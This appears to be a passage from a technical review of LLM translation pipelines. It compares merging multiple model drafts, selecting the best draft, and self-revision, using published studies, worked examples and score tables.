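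Experts also rated translations from 0 to 4 for the report, but of the report's own models they rated only the base model, which scored 3.19 against 3.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zheng and colleagues also report that their models came first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, but that result predates the competition's human scores.

In one published example, Chimera's translation keeps a contribution that only one candidate made. An English forum post mentions returning to "d2", players' shorthand for the game *Diablo II*. Five of the six Chinese candidates left "d2" as it was, and one used a short Chinese name for the game. Chimera wrote out the full title. The candidate with the Chinese name had also added a word for "runes", which isn't in the English, to the title a player gives a game room. Chimera left that word out. A selector could have used the Chinese name only by also accepting the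 added word.

### Merging in layers

If reading several answers helps a model write a better one, then doing it again might help further. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, built a system on this idea. Several models answer a request. In the next layer, each of several models reads the request and all the answers and writes a new answer. This repeats until a single model writes the final one:

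input to layer *i* + 1 = the original request + every answer from layer *i*

The prompt contains a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect and an instruction to write a refined reply that doesn't simply copy them. With six models and three layers, the system needs 13 calls to produce six answers, six merged answers and a final one.

Wang and colleagues tested merging answers from several models on 805 general instructions. A GPT-4 judge estimated how often each system's answer would beat that of a fixed GPT-4 model, with a correction for length. The six open models together scored 65.1 per cent, against 57.5 for GPT-4o and 51.3 for WizardLM, the best of the six alone. The study did not test translation. On a separate test, the merged answers were slightly wordier than the final model's own, which could be a problem in translation, where extra words are often errors.

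The choice of merging model made a large difference. In a version with two layers, all six models wrote first answers and Wang and colleagues changed only the model that merged them:

| Model | Score alone | Score when it merged all six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 110B | 43.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 36.6 | 59.3 |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 45.0 |
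| DBRX | – | 41.5 |

Every model with both scores did better when given the others' answers than alone, which is the main finding in favour of merging. But the pipeline scored lower with Mixtral, Llama or DBRX as the merging model than WizardLM did on its own. WizardLM was the strongest model alone but only the third best at merging, so a team can't assume that its best translator is also its best merging model.

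*Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a similar split on a task closer to translation. Three models each wrote a report on the errors in a translation, and one model merged the reports. Claude Opus 4.6 merged them much better than GPT-5.4 did, even though Opus found fewer of the errors when working alone.

Adding layers also creates more chances to lose good material, because each layer receives only the original request and the previous layer's answers. If every model in the second layer drops a good phrase, the final model never receives it. *VeriMoA* (2025), a paper on writing hardware code automatically, describes this loss as the main weakness of the standard design and attributes it to models inventing content or merging answers badly. It also notes a variant called Self-MoA, which takes all its first answers from one strong model.

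### Combining models word by word

All these methods merge finished texts. Models can also work together while the text is still being written, which Cui, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AdaFuse*, do a few words at a time. Every model starts from the same source and the same partial translation, and the system repeats three steps:

1. Each model proposes the next word. If it is confident, it goes on, up to three words. The measure of confidence is the gap between its two most probable first tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the gap must be at least 0.7.
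2. Every model scores every proposal, including those of the other models, by how improbable it finds the words.
3. The system adds the proposal with the lowest average score to the translation, and all the models continue from there.

For *K* models and a proposal *s* of *T* tokens, the score is

F(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ [ −(1/T) · Σₜ log pₖ(token *t* of *s*, given the text so far) ]

The translation of one German sentence about Singapore consisted of ten such pieces, starting with "Singapore", "is generally a" and "very safe place". No model had to read and rewrite a finished draft, and the method could reject one model's bad word in favor of a better one before the rest of the sentence depended on it.

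Cui and colleagues tested this with two small open models on 1,012 sentences in each direction between English and German. These are BLEU scores:

| | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B alone | 40.64 | 29.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.78 | 31.33 |
| LLM-Blender, from the same two models | 41.56 | 34.45 |
| AdaFuse | 45.25 | 39.83 |

AdaFuse clearly beat the better of its two models in both directions, while LLM-Blender's fused texts did so only into German. But BLEU was the only measure of translation quality, and the two models being combined are far weaker than those in a current pipeline. Adding a weaker model can also lower accuracy. On school mathematics problems, Llama alone solved 81.1 per cent and Mistral 61.7 per cent, and the two together solved 79.2 per cent.

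The main practical obstacle is that every model must report the probability of another model's words. Many commercial services don't provide this, so a team that wants to combine GPT, Gemini and Claude usually has to merge finished texts. Merging whole drafts also lets the merging model read them in full before it writes, while AdaFuse adds words in order and doesn't go back to change them. The merging model can also follow instructions about tone or terminology.

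### Errors that merging can introduce

A merged text can mix wordings that don't belong together. In one of Suzuki and colleagues' English dialogues, a client doesn't want other people to see an unflattering side of themselves. Grok-4 called it "my uncool side", and the merged dialogue called it "a pathetic side of myself". Each dialogue was consistent on its own, but the evaluation drew the earlier turns from a randomly chosen system, so the judges saw the counsellor in the merged version say "pathetic" after the client had said "uncool". The counsellor seemed to be making the client's self-description harsher, and the judges preferred Grok-4's line.

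Suzuki and colleagues reasonably blame the design of the experiment, but it still shows how much one mismatched word can matter. A merging model that took the client's line from one draft and the counsellor's from another would produce the same clash. Suzuki's refiner was given the whole dialogue and told to keep terms consistent. A pipeline that merges a long document in separate pieces lacks that protection unless it also gives the model the earlier pieces.

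A merging model can also copy an error that only a few candidates contain. One of Chimera's published examples is a Chinese sentence about a 1948 Ford Mercury driving through Monroe, Georgia, towards a small bridge. Of the six English candidates, two had "Moorestown Bridge", two had "Moore's Bay Bridge", one had "Moore's Bend Bridge" and one described a bridge over "Moore Creek". The place is very probably Moore's Ford Bridge, near Monroe. Chimera wrote "Moorestown Bridge" in a smooth sentence that gives the reader no sign that the name is a guess.

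Chimera also handled a minority wording well in the same sentence. In only two candidates, the car "sped through" the crowd, and both had invented a driver, George White in one and Steve Myers in the other. Chimera kept the verb and left out the drivers.

Finally, a merging model can write something that none of the candidates contain. In one *GenTranslate* example, all five candidates have white smoke "escaping" or "escapes" from a plant. The merged version has smoke "coming out of the plant", and the human translation has it "coming from the plant". The merged version scored 58.8 BLEU, compared with 34.2 for the best candidate. A reader would see little difference between the two verbs, so much of that gain reflects a lucky match in wording. The merging model also never saw the German, so it could not check whether its new verb was right. *GenTranslate* attributes such invented wording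 to having too many candidates, but its scores fell by only 0.2 points between ten candidates and fifteen, which is weak support for that explanation.

New wording is less risky when the merging model can read the source, and the model can then correct an error that all the candidates share. All six candidates for the Monroe sentence had the car crossing the bridge, although in the Chinese it was only heading there. Chimera got the movement right with "on its way towards the tiny Moorestown Bridge".

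## The case for one model that revises its own draft

A merging model reads other models' drafts and also gives the text a second pass. People who favour self-revision think much of the benefit comes from the second pass, which one strong model can do alone. Drafting and revising take two calls to one service, while merging three drafts takes four calls to several services. With self-revision, as with selecting one draft, a single model chooses all the wording.

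A second pass plausibly helps because a language model writes from left to right, so when it translates the first sentence it doesn't yet know how it will translate the second. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, tested this with Qwen3 32B. They cut documents into 633 overlapping pairs of sentences, so that each sentence counted once as the first of a pair and once as the second. On the first pass, sentences scored clearly lower on COMET when they came first. When the model translated the pair again with its first attempt in the prompt, the first sentences caught up. The model had lacked its own finished text, which it can produce without another model.

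In *GenTranslate*, rewriting a single candidate brought only a small part of the gain from merging several, which is some evidence against having one model revise its own draft. But the model in that test never saw the source text, whereas a model revising its own translation normally does.

### Marking errors, then correcting them

*North Small Translate* describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere that can play three roles in turn. The receptionist's message from model C shows how this works:

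1. The model translates the text: "Bitte bleib dran; Dr. Lane ist gegen Viertel nach drei zurück."
2. In a second call, it reads the source and the draft and marks the errors. Here it should mark "bleib" as too familiar and "gegen" ("around") as a mistranslation of "by".
3. In a third call, it receives the marked errors and corrects the draft: "Bitte bleiben Sie dran; Dr. Lane ist bis Viertel nach drei zurück."

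The result has no errors, and only one model was used. But Cohere had trained that model for these roles, with data that included error marking and post-editing (correcting an existing translation). It kept an edited example only if the edit had raised the draft's score. A model without this training may do worse at both tasks.

| | Single pass | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| WMT26 texts, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 84.4 |
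| WMT24++ (mostly older, easier texts), xCOMET | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Glossary terms used correctly | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| Long documents, xCOMET | 48.9 | 47.8 |
| Web pages and data files, format and completeness | 93.7 | 93.3 |

The loop gained 0.8 points on the newest texts and lost a little on three other tests. The largest loss was on glossary terms, perhaps because the correcting step replaced some of the prescribed words. The loop's effect also varied widely between languages. French, German and Dutch scored the same with and without it, while Bengali rose from 82.8 to 87.5 and Hebrew from 83.3 to 87.1. Icelandic fell slightly. Cohere did not use the loop in its WMT26 entry, so the competition's human scores for that entry can't show whether annotators notice the gain.

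The Cohere team presents the loop as a substitute for reasoning, the long intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. They consider reasoning too slow and costly for bulk translation, so they trained their model to answer directly and offer the loop for jobs that can wait. They argue that separate, targeted steps recover the benefits usually associated with reasoning models. In their own comparison, the best competing model that used reasoning, Qwen 3.5 397B, scored 81.6 on the WMT26 texts, two points below their model's score from a single pass.

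It isn't clear that reasoning had much benefit to recover. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on translation from English into nine languages, with and without reasoning. All four had higher average xCOMET scores without it. The difference was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4 and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The models revised very little in their written reasoning. They mostly split the text into pieces and translated each piece once. Rajaee and colleagues counted "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of a second thought, and found about one for every nine or ten texts with DeepSeek-R1 and fewer than one per hundred with Claude.

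They then built the missing revision into training data. An earlier Cohere translation model drafted translations of 320,000 documents, revised each for accuracy and then for fluency, and produced a final version. The MetricX score improved by at least half a point, roughly half a minor error, in fewer than one document in ten. The team trained a reasoning model on those 28,000 documents, and its translations got better. So a model can learn to revise usefully, but most of the drafts had almost nothing to correct.

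### One round of edits

In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Amazon researchers Wang and Wu (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate product texts from English into six languages. Claude Opus 4.5 then listed the errors and suggested a replacement for each. Its prompt also included similar segments from the company's past translations. A third model applied the fixes under instructions to change nothing else, and the researchers tried seven models in this role.

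The best editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised COMET from 86.4 to 89.9 for German and from 87.8 to 90.8 for Chinese. Much of that gain came from the past translations, since the same setup without them gained 0.2 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. COMET compared each output with the company's own translations, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with the company's usual wording. Scores on CometKiwi, which uses no reference translation, fell for Italian and Japanese with all seven editors.

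When Wang and Wu had Opus find and fix errors in a single call, it scored higher than every pair of separate critic and editor models for French, Italian and Japanese, but lower than the best pair for German, Chinese and Spanish. They conclude that separating the two jobs works better, but their full results are less clear and provide quite good evidence for giving both jobs to one strong model.

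The finding about repeated editing is firmer. Each of the seven models checked Sonnet 4.5's German edits and could edit again. They reopened between 5 and 32 per cent of the segments. COMET scores fell with five models, by up to 1.86 points, stayed level with one, and rose by 0.14 points when Sonnet 4.5 checked its own work. One round of targeted edits was enough, and further rounds mostly brought needless changes. One round took a median of about 11 seconds per segment and an average of nearly 18, with most of that time spent finding the errors.

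### Asking again for a better version

The simplest form of revision gives the model no list of errors. In Wu and colleagues' method, called sequential sampling, the model translates the text and then repeatedly receives the same request: "Please translate again for a better version." Each new translation follows the earlier ones in the same conversation. After 30 rounds, CometKiwi scores all the versions and the system returns the one with the highest score.

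They compared this with 30 independent translations from the same model, using the same selector. The test covered 960 segments of WMT24++, from English into six languages. Higher COMET scores and lower MetricX scores are better.

| | Qwen3 32B, COMET | Qwen3 32B, MetricX | GPT-4o-mini, COMET | GPT-4o-mini, MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | 81.33 | 3.98 | 82.22 | 3.56 |
| Second, no selector | 82.11 | 3.40 | 82.86 | 3.13 |
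| Third, no selector | 82.13 | 3.25 | 82.93 | 3.00 |
| Best of 30 independent | 83.47 | 3.01 | 83.81 | 2.86 |
| Best of 30 in sequence, full history | 83.28 | 2.69 | 83.96 | 2.51 |
| Best of 30 in sequence, short history | **83.72** | **2.56** | **84.23** | **2.50** |

One extra pass, with no selector, achieved between a third and two-fifths of the best improvement from 30 drafts and a selector. This is the strongest efficiency argument for revision. Without a selector, later rounds added little, and scores in some languages began to fall. A longer series of revisions therefore needs a selector, which brings back the problem of choosing well among drafts.

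With the selector, the sequence clearly beat the independent translations on MetricX. On COMET, the sequence with the full history scored slightly below the independent translations for Qwen3 32B and slightly above them for GPT-4o-mini. It beat them for both models only with the short history. For the smaller Qwen3 4B, the sequence had a smaller advantage on MetricX and none on COMET. Sequential drafts do best when there are few of them, because independent samples repeat one another more in the early rounds, while the sequence begins to repeat itself later.

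Shortening the history reduced the repetition. In the last row, the model received only its first and latest translations, and the scores improved on almost every measure. On the researchers' machines, a run took about 14 hours per language with the full history, just over four with the short history, and about four with independent samples. Wu and colleagues' WMT26 entry also uses a short history.

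Native speakers also compared the Qwen3 32B translations in five of the languages, without knowing which method had produced each one. Wu and colleagues report that the second translation beat the first on accuracy, fluency and style. Their raw counts support this for fluency, where annotators preferred the second translation 88 times and the first 42 times. On accuracy the count was 100 to 95, and the second translation's lead came entirely from Arabic.

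The best of the 30 sequential drafts beat the independent samples on fluency by 60 to 22 but lost to them on accuracy by 88 to 119. The researchers suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation fills with translations. They warn that readers have trouble catching a small error in a fluent translation. Unpaid volunteers judged up to 100 segments per comparison, so the exact margins are uncertain.

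### Small models with a revision step

If a second pass helps so much, a small model that revises its own draft might compete with a large model. Two teams tried this at WMT25.

Grubišić and Korenčić (2025), in *IRB-MT at WMT25 Translation Task*, used Gemma 3 12B, an open model small enough for the competition's limited-resources track. The model translated each paragraph, then was given its translation and prompted to reason about improvements in about 300 words and write a new version. The organisers' automatic ranking, which combines several metrics, placed this system above plain Gemma on 29 of 31 language pairs. In the team's own check with MetricX, the system scored about the same as plain Gemma or only slightly better on most pairs.

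Even with the revision step, the system ranked below most teams in its track on most language pairs, probably because those teams had trained their models for translation. Human annotators scored it on 13 pairs, and on most of these it ranked at or below the median of the systems they evaluated.

In *Multi-agentMT*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4o-mini translate a text, then list the errors in its draft with a correction for each. A program inserted the corrections, and the model proofread the result by writing five alternatives and choosing one. In early tests the model often reported no errors, so Kim removed that option and required at least one correction for every text.

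The entry received only automatic rankings. Its best result was for English to Serbian in Latin script, where it came in the top 42 per cent of its track. It was near the bottom for Japanese, Russian and Romanian. The three steps together cost $48 for the whole test set, compared with $6 for the translation step alone. Kim estimates that one pass with GPT-4.1 would have cost about $82 and argues that the cheaper pipeline reaches comparable quality in some languages. But the pipeline ranked above GPT-4.1 on only one of 31 language pairs.

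A separate test measured the effect of each step on translations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The forced corrections lowered COMET by 1.9 points for Icelandic and 3.2 for Serbian. Proofreading then brought Icelandic to 0.5 points above the original draft but left Serbian 1.1 below it. The correcting step accounted for $33 of the $48 cost. On long passages, the proofreading step sometimes dropped text, and in one published example about half the content disappeared.

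The localisation company DATAmundi sells a similar loop to business customers. Di Rosa and Peszynski (2026), in *AIDA Agents*, report the company's own evaluation of three versions:

| Version | How it works | Average BLEU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA LLM | One language model translates, then one call edits and one rates | 39.8 |
| AIDA MultiLLM | Up to three models translate, a rater picks one, then an editor revises it | 39.7 |
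| AIDA NMT | A conventional translation engine drafts, then language models edit and rate | 40.6 |

The best of the three AIDA versions beat GPT-4o, DeepL and the other systems tested on ten of the 11 languages, but the best version was picked separately for each language after seeing the scores. The version with one translator beat the version with several on seven languages, with about half as many calls. This is only weak evidence that the extra translators add little, because BLEU rewards matching the wording of one human translation. Di Rosa and Peszynski also don't score any version's first draft before editing, so their figures can't show what the revision contributed.

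### Missed errors and needless edits

One objection is that a model may not recognise its own mistakes. If it took "hold the line" literally when translating, it may do so again when checking and leave the error in. It may also mistake a correct phrase for an error and make it worse.

Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tested this with seven open models of up to about 27 billion parameters. Each model translated 1,000 parliamentary sentences in each of six directions. All seven models then criticised every translation, and the original translator revised it once per critic. These are average xCOMET scores:

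| | xCOMET |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 83.46 |
| Revised after the model's own criticism | 81.40 |
| Revised after criticism, average over all seven critics | 82.13 |
| Revised after criticism from the best other model, chosen afterwards | 83.32 |

Self-criticism made the translations worse for six of the seven models. Even the best outside critic, chosen after the scores were known, only brought the translations back to about their original quality. The strongest models' translations tended to decline most, because those models changed sentences that had little wrong with them.

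The amount of criticism also mattered. Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite the comments in a short version, with the score, the main problem and a recommendation, and a long version with all the detail. Revisions averaged 83.30 after short comments and 80.67 after long ones. A second pass with no criticism raised the score by 0.39 on a smaller sample, which suggests that the second pass helps and the criticism lowers the score. These results may not apply to larger models or to models trained to find errors, as Cohere's was.

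The largest human evaluation of revision included stronger models. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had professional translators assess more than a million words of literary translation in seven language directions. The models revised their own drafts after a plain request for a better version. These are the changes in human MQM scores, where the overall figure is not an average of the other three:

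| | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

All four models improved overall, and the translators' general scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points. But accuracy rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose drafts had been the least accurate. The other three models' translations read better but became slightly less accurate. Every model improved less overall when it listed the errors first than when it was given the plain request, and the errors the models listed overlapped little with those a separate judge model found.

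Revision did better on accuracy in a smaller comparison of DeepSeek-V3's drafts and revisions in German and Spanish. When translators preferred one version for accuracy, they chose the revision in 51 of 67 cases, though in only 14 of 27 in German. For fluency, they chose it in 78 of 80 cases.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the models revised as a human editor would, by concentrating on the doubtful parts of a draft. They checked whether the revised words were those to which the model had first given a low probability. The probabilities predicted which words would change only about as well as random guessing. The revisions were spread across the text, which fits general rewriting better than targeted repair.

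Models rewrote much more of a draft when they revised less text at once. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 changed only one or two per cent of the words when they revised a whole document in one call, but about 18 to 30 per cent when they revised it sentence by sentence with the full document in the prompt. Revising by sentence also generally improved the translations more. Across the nine models tested, the most reliable method was to translate the whole document, then revise it in small pieces.

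The reviser mattered more than the draft. With an automatic judge scoring out of 100, DeepSeek-V3 raised a draft by the much weaker Qwen2.5-14B from 64.8 to 88.3 in three rounds. It raised its own draft from 85.7 to 89.8. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's draft, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round.

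## Does a merged translation beat the best candidate?

Suzuki and colleagues compared their merged dialogues only with each model's own draft, so a good selector might have done as well with the same drafts. A fair test of merging against selecting has to give both methods the same candidates. Few researchers have done this for translation, and their results conflict. Merging mostly did better when a good scorer guided it or when the selector was poor.

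A study can compare a merged translation with the average candidate, the candidate a selector picked, or the best candidate in the pool, called the oracle. Only a win over the oracle shows that merging produced a better translation than any selector could have returned.

### Choosing and rewriting with ChatGPT

An early test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, had it translate texts from the 2022 WMT competition between English and German, Russian, Czech and Ukrainian, in both directions. For each sentence they drew five candidates at a high temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied. They then compared four ways of getting from five candidates to one translation:

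- **ChooseBest** presented the candidates to GPT-3.5 as a multiple-choice question.
- **GenerateBest** showed GPT-3.5 the candidates and asked for a final translation, which could be new or a copy.
- QE reranking returned the candidate with the highest CometKiwi score.
- MBR decoding used COMET as its similarity measure.

These are averages over the eight directions:

| | COMET | BLEURT | Tokens paid for, relative to one translation |
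|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, low temperature | 87.1 | 77.0 | 1 |
| One translation, high temperature | 86.5 | 76.2 | 1 |
| ChooseBest | 87.1 | 76.9 | 5.4 |
| GenerateBest | 87.0 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| QE reranking | 87.6 | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| MBR decoding | 87.8 | 77.4 | 2.5 |

The two methods with an external scorer did better and used half as many tokens. COMET is biased towards MBR here because MBR used it to choose, but both external methods also lead by about half a point on BLEURT. Choosing and rewriting by GPT-3.5 scored about the same. Both only regained the quality lost to the high temperature, which left them level with a single ordinary translation. GenerateBest also stayed at least 1.3 COMET points below the oracle in every translation direction, so the pool contained better candidates that GPT-3.5 neither found nor improved on.

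Farinhas and colleagues dropped both GPT-3.5 methods at that point and relied on automatic metrics for the comparison. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by present standards, but it does suggest that letting a model rewrite the candidates helps little if the model can't tell which one is better.

### Building a translation from pieces

Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, designed a merging method around an external scorer. No language model writes the final text. A program takes pieces from the candidates, and a QE model, CometKiwi, decides which pieces to keep. The method, QE-fusion, works like this:

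1. Score every candidate with CometKiwi and take the highest as the base.
2. Compare the base with the other candidates and list the places where they differ, with the alternative wordings for each place.
3. At the first such place, make a new version of the text for each alternative.
4. Score all the versions, including the unchanged one, and keep the best few. This shortlist is called the beam.
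5. Go to the next place and repeat with every version in the beam.
6. After the last place, return the version with the highest score.

Their example is a headline about a fire. One candidate has the right verb, "extinguished", but has the fire "in" a French chemical plant, where "at" is more idiomatic. Another has "at" but the wrong verb, "cleared". With invented scores and a beam of two, the program would go through these versions:

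| Stage | Version | QE score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fire in French chemical plant extinguished | 0.80 | yes |
| "in" or "at" | Fire at French chemical plant extinguished | 0.84 | yes |
| | Fire in French chemical plant extinguished | 0.80 | yes |
| "extinguished" or "cleared" | Fire at French chemical plant extinguished | 0.84 | **returned** |
| | Fire in French chemical plant extinguished | 0.80 | yes |
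| | Fire at French chemical plant cleared | 0.74 | no |
| | Fire in French chemical plant cleared | 0.71 | no |

The beam matters when two changes only work together. In the receptionist's message, candidate A ("Bitte halten Sie die Leitung") is the base and candidate B ("Bitte bleiben Sie am Apparat") is the alternative. Compared word by word, they differ in the verb and the final phrase. Changing only the verb gives "Bitte bleiben Sie die Leitung", which is ungrammatical and should score badly. If the program kept only one version at each stage, it would discard that version and never reach the correct "bleiben Sie am Apparat". A wider beam can keep it until the second change fixes the grammar.

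QE-fusion uses only wording that appears in some candidate, so it could not have written that the doctor will *call* back, as a merging model might. It can still combine pieces that don't fit together, and it relies on CometKiwi's scores to rule those combinations out.

The program never discards its highest-scoring version, so the result can't score lower on CometKiwi than the best candidate. A higher CometKiwi score would therefore not be evidence that the merged translation is better. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis used COMET and BLEURT instead. COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, with the same training procedure and number of parameters, so BLEURT is the more independent check.

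They ran the method on five candidates per sentence from each of six language models and two sizes of NLLB, a conventional translation model. QE-fusion had the best score in 50 of 56 comparisons with the language models, against ordinary decoding, QE reranking and MBR. The table gives its average lead in BLEURT points on English to German, English to Russian, Chinese to English and German to French:

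| Model that wrote the candidates | Lead over QE reranking | Lead over MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| PolyLM 1.7B | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| XGLM 2.9B | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| ALMA 7B (specialised for translation) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Tower 7B (specialised for translation) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The comparison with QE reranking is the best-controlled test of merging in the literature. Both methods used the same candidates and the same scorer, CometKiwi, and differed only in whether they combined pieces of candidates or chose a whole one. Combining scored higher with every model, but its lead shrank as the models improved, from 1.5 points with PolyLM to half a point with Tower. On COMET, its lead over MBR was only about 0.2 points for Mistral, ALMA and Tower, though MBR had used that metric to choose its translations.

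Vernikos and Popescu-Belis think the variety of the candidates explains part of this. NLLB's candidates resemble one another more than a language model's do, which leaves fewer places to improve. When they raised the temperature to get more varied candidates, QE-fusion's lead over reranking grew slightly, but very high temperatures made both methods worse. The best results came at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.6.

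Another QE-fusion experiment used XGLM for English to German and varied the number of candidates from 5 to 200. QE-fusion beat reranking and MBR at every size. With 5, 10 or 25 candidates, it matched an oracle that used the human translation to pick the candidate with the best COMET score. But the comparison was in BLEURT, so the pool may have contained a candidate with a higher BLEURT score than the oracle's pick. The result is therefore good evidence that QE-fusion is better than most selectors, but weaker evidence that it matches the best candidate in the pool.

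QE-fusion often produced translations that sampling more drafts would not have. With pools of five candidates, more than half of its outputs did not appear among 200 samples from XGLM, and fewer than 40 per cent were identical to one of the five candidates. The method is also practical to run, since its running time grew only in proportion to the number of candidates.

These comparisons included no human evaluation, and a program that searches for wordings CometKiwi scores highly will also find wordings it overrates. The half-point BLEURT gain from Tower's candidates could be a real improvement, or it could reflect errors that BLEURT shares with COMET-style metrics.

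### One strong model reading five drafts

QE-fusion recombines pieces of the candidate translations, while most merging pipelines have a large language model write the merged text. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) test this LLM-based approach most directly in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. They work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the company behind *North Small Translate*, and call their method Fusion-of-N.

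Command A, a Cohere model with 111 billion parameters, wrote five translations of each text in WMT24++, from English into ten languages. For selection, a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, scored the five and returned the highest. This reward model was general-purpose, not specific to translation. For merging, Command A read the instruction and all five drafts in random order, wrote a short comparison of their strengths and weaknesses, and then wrote a new version. Khairi and colleagues found in early trials that the prompt had to tell the model to avoid the worst parts as well as keep the best.

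All translations were scored with xCOMET, using human references. Merging beat best-of-N in all ten languages, by 5.0 points in German and 11.4 in Korean. It also beat the oracle, the draft with the highest xCOMET score of the five, in German, Russian and Chinese, with a lead of 0.8 points in Chinese. In the other seven languages, the oracle scored higher than the merged text.

Those three wins are the strongest evidence that merging can beat selecting the best candidate. The oracle here chose drafts using the same metric that scored the result, so no selector could score higher on that metric. A real selector can't see the reference, so merging can be useful without beating the oracle.

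The lead over best-of-N is much less convincing, because it is too large. Khairi and colleagues' chart shows merging 16.3 points ahead of best-of-N in Chinese, where it was only 0.8 points ahead of the oracle. The reward model must have picked drafts that scored, on average, about 15 points below the best of the five, which makes it a very poor selector of translations, at least by xCOMET. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Their summary of the results gives it as 3.7 points, but the leads in the chart average about 7.5.

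The study didn't test a translation QE model or a pairwise judge as the selector. On general chat prompts, it used the same language models both to score candidates for best-of-N and to merge them. Small models worked better as scorers. Merging needed a larger model and kept improving with size, gaining 5.5 percentage points in win rate between a 27-billion-parameter model and Command A. A pipeline with a small model might therefore do better with selection, and one with a large model might do better with merging, though nobody has repeated this test on translation.

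In the same paper, best-of-N beat merging on school mathematics problems in every one of seven languages except German, by at most 2.8 points. The selector was better suited to this task than to translation, where merging won easily. Khairi and colleagues point out that reward models usually get plenty of training on mathematics. Rewriting also mostly lost to selection in Kanojia and colleagues' pipeline, which used translation QE models as the selector, though the deciding metric favoured the selected texts.

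In Khairi and colleagues' translation test, Command A wrote and merged the drafts. They describe this as an effective form of self-refinement, so some of the gain may come from the second pass and not from having five drafts. A fair check would compare the merged version with a single draft revised by Command A. The work on self-revision suggests that revision alone could account for a good part of the gain.

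They also matched strings between merged chat answers and the drafts behind them. More than 80 per cent of the merged text appeared in one of the drafts, even when a much smaller model had written the drafts. The first two drafts in the prompt contributed slightly more than the rest, a mild position bias. So the merging model mostly copied and joined parts of the drafts, as QE-fusion does, and added a little wording of its own.

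In a second experiment, Khairi and colleagues used merged and selected answers as training data. Five open models answered 10,000 general prompts in English and in machine translations into nine other languages. The researchers then trained one copy of a 111-billion-parameter model on the reward model's picks and another on the merged answers. The model averaged 82.0 xCOMET on WMT24++ before this training, 83.0 after training on the picks and 83.8 after training on the merged answers. The difference between the two copies was statistically significant in seven of ten languages. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was about half a point in favor of the merged answers. The experiment shows that merged answers are better training data in general, but it is only indirect evidence about merging translations because the prompts weren't translation tasks.

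### Korean court records

The pipeline that Jeong and Kang built for Korean royal records uses Fusion-of-N to merge five drafts by one model. They also tried best-of-N in its place, with these scores against the human translations:

| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 37.9 | 0.616 | 61.5 |
| Best-of-N | 38.3 | 0.622 | 62.1 |
| Fusion-of-N | 38.5 | 0.625 | 62.5 |

In Jeong and Kang's comparison, best-of-N achieved nearly 80 per cent of merging's gain on BLEU and about 60 per cent on chrF++, leaving merging ahead by 0.13 BLEU points and 0.38 chrF++ points. They report no significance test, and they don't explain how best-of-N scored the drafts in their account of the comparison.

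The two methods also had different information. The merging prompt included a dozen translated records, found by searching with both the Hanja text and the English drafts. Best-of-N couldn't use these new examples because it only returned an existing draft. Some of merging's small lead may therefore come from the additional reference material.

The pipeline compares better once cost is considered. Merging four drafts, each written with 12 example records in the prompt, scored 61.5 on chrF++, the same as a single draft with 64 examples. The merged version cost $2.64 for the test set and the single draft cost $5.65, though the merged version scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU. Dozens of examples make a prompt expensive, so several drafts with fewer examples may be a reasonable substitute.

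Jeong and Kang also published three examples of merging. In the best one, a governor presents the king with a white bird of prey. Two of the three drafts shown call it a "white falcon", while one calls it a "white goshawk", as does the human translator. The merged version correctly keeps "white goshawk", which MBR decoding would tend to reject because only a minority of the drafts use it.

But the merged sentence is identical to the goshawk draft except for a capital letter in "Governor", so a good selector could have returned the same sentence. In another example, about the king receiving officials at the morning assembly, the merged text copies the first draft word for word. In the third, one draft breaks off halfway, and the merged text follows the complete draft with "as follows" changed to "stating". The model showed good judgement in all three examples, but combining drafts didn't matter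 in any of them.

Human experts rated only the model that Jeong and Kang trained on the merged translations. Jeong and Kang's comparison of merging with selection therefore relies on three metrics that reward matching the wording of one human translation. They also don't report an oracle score, meaning the score of the best of the five drafts for each text, so their results don't show whether the merged texts were better than the best draft.

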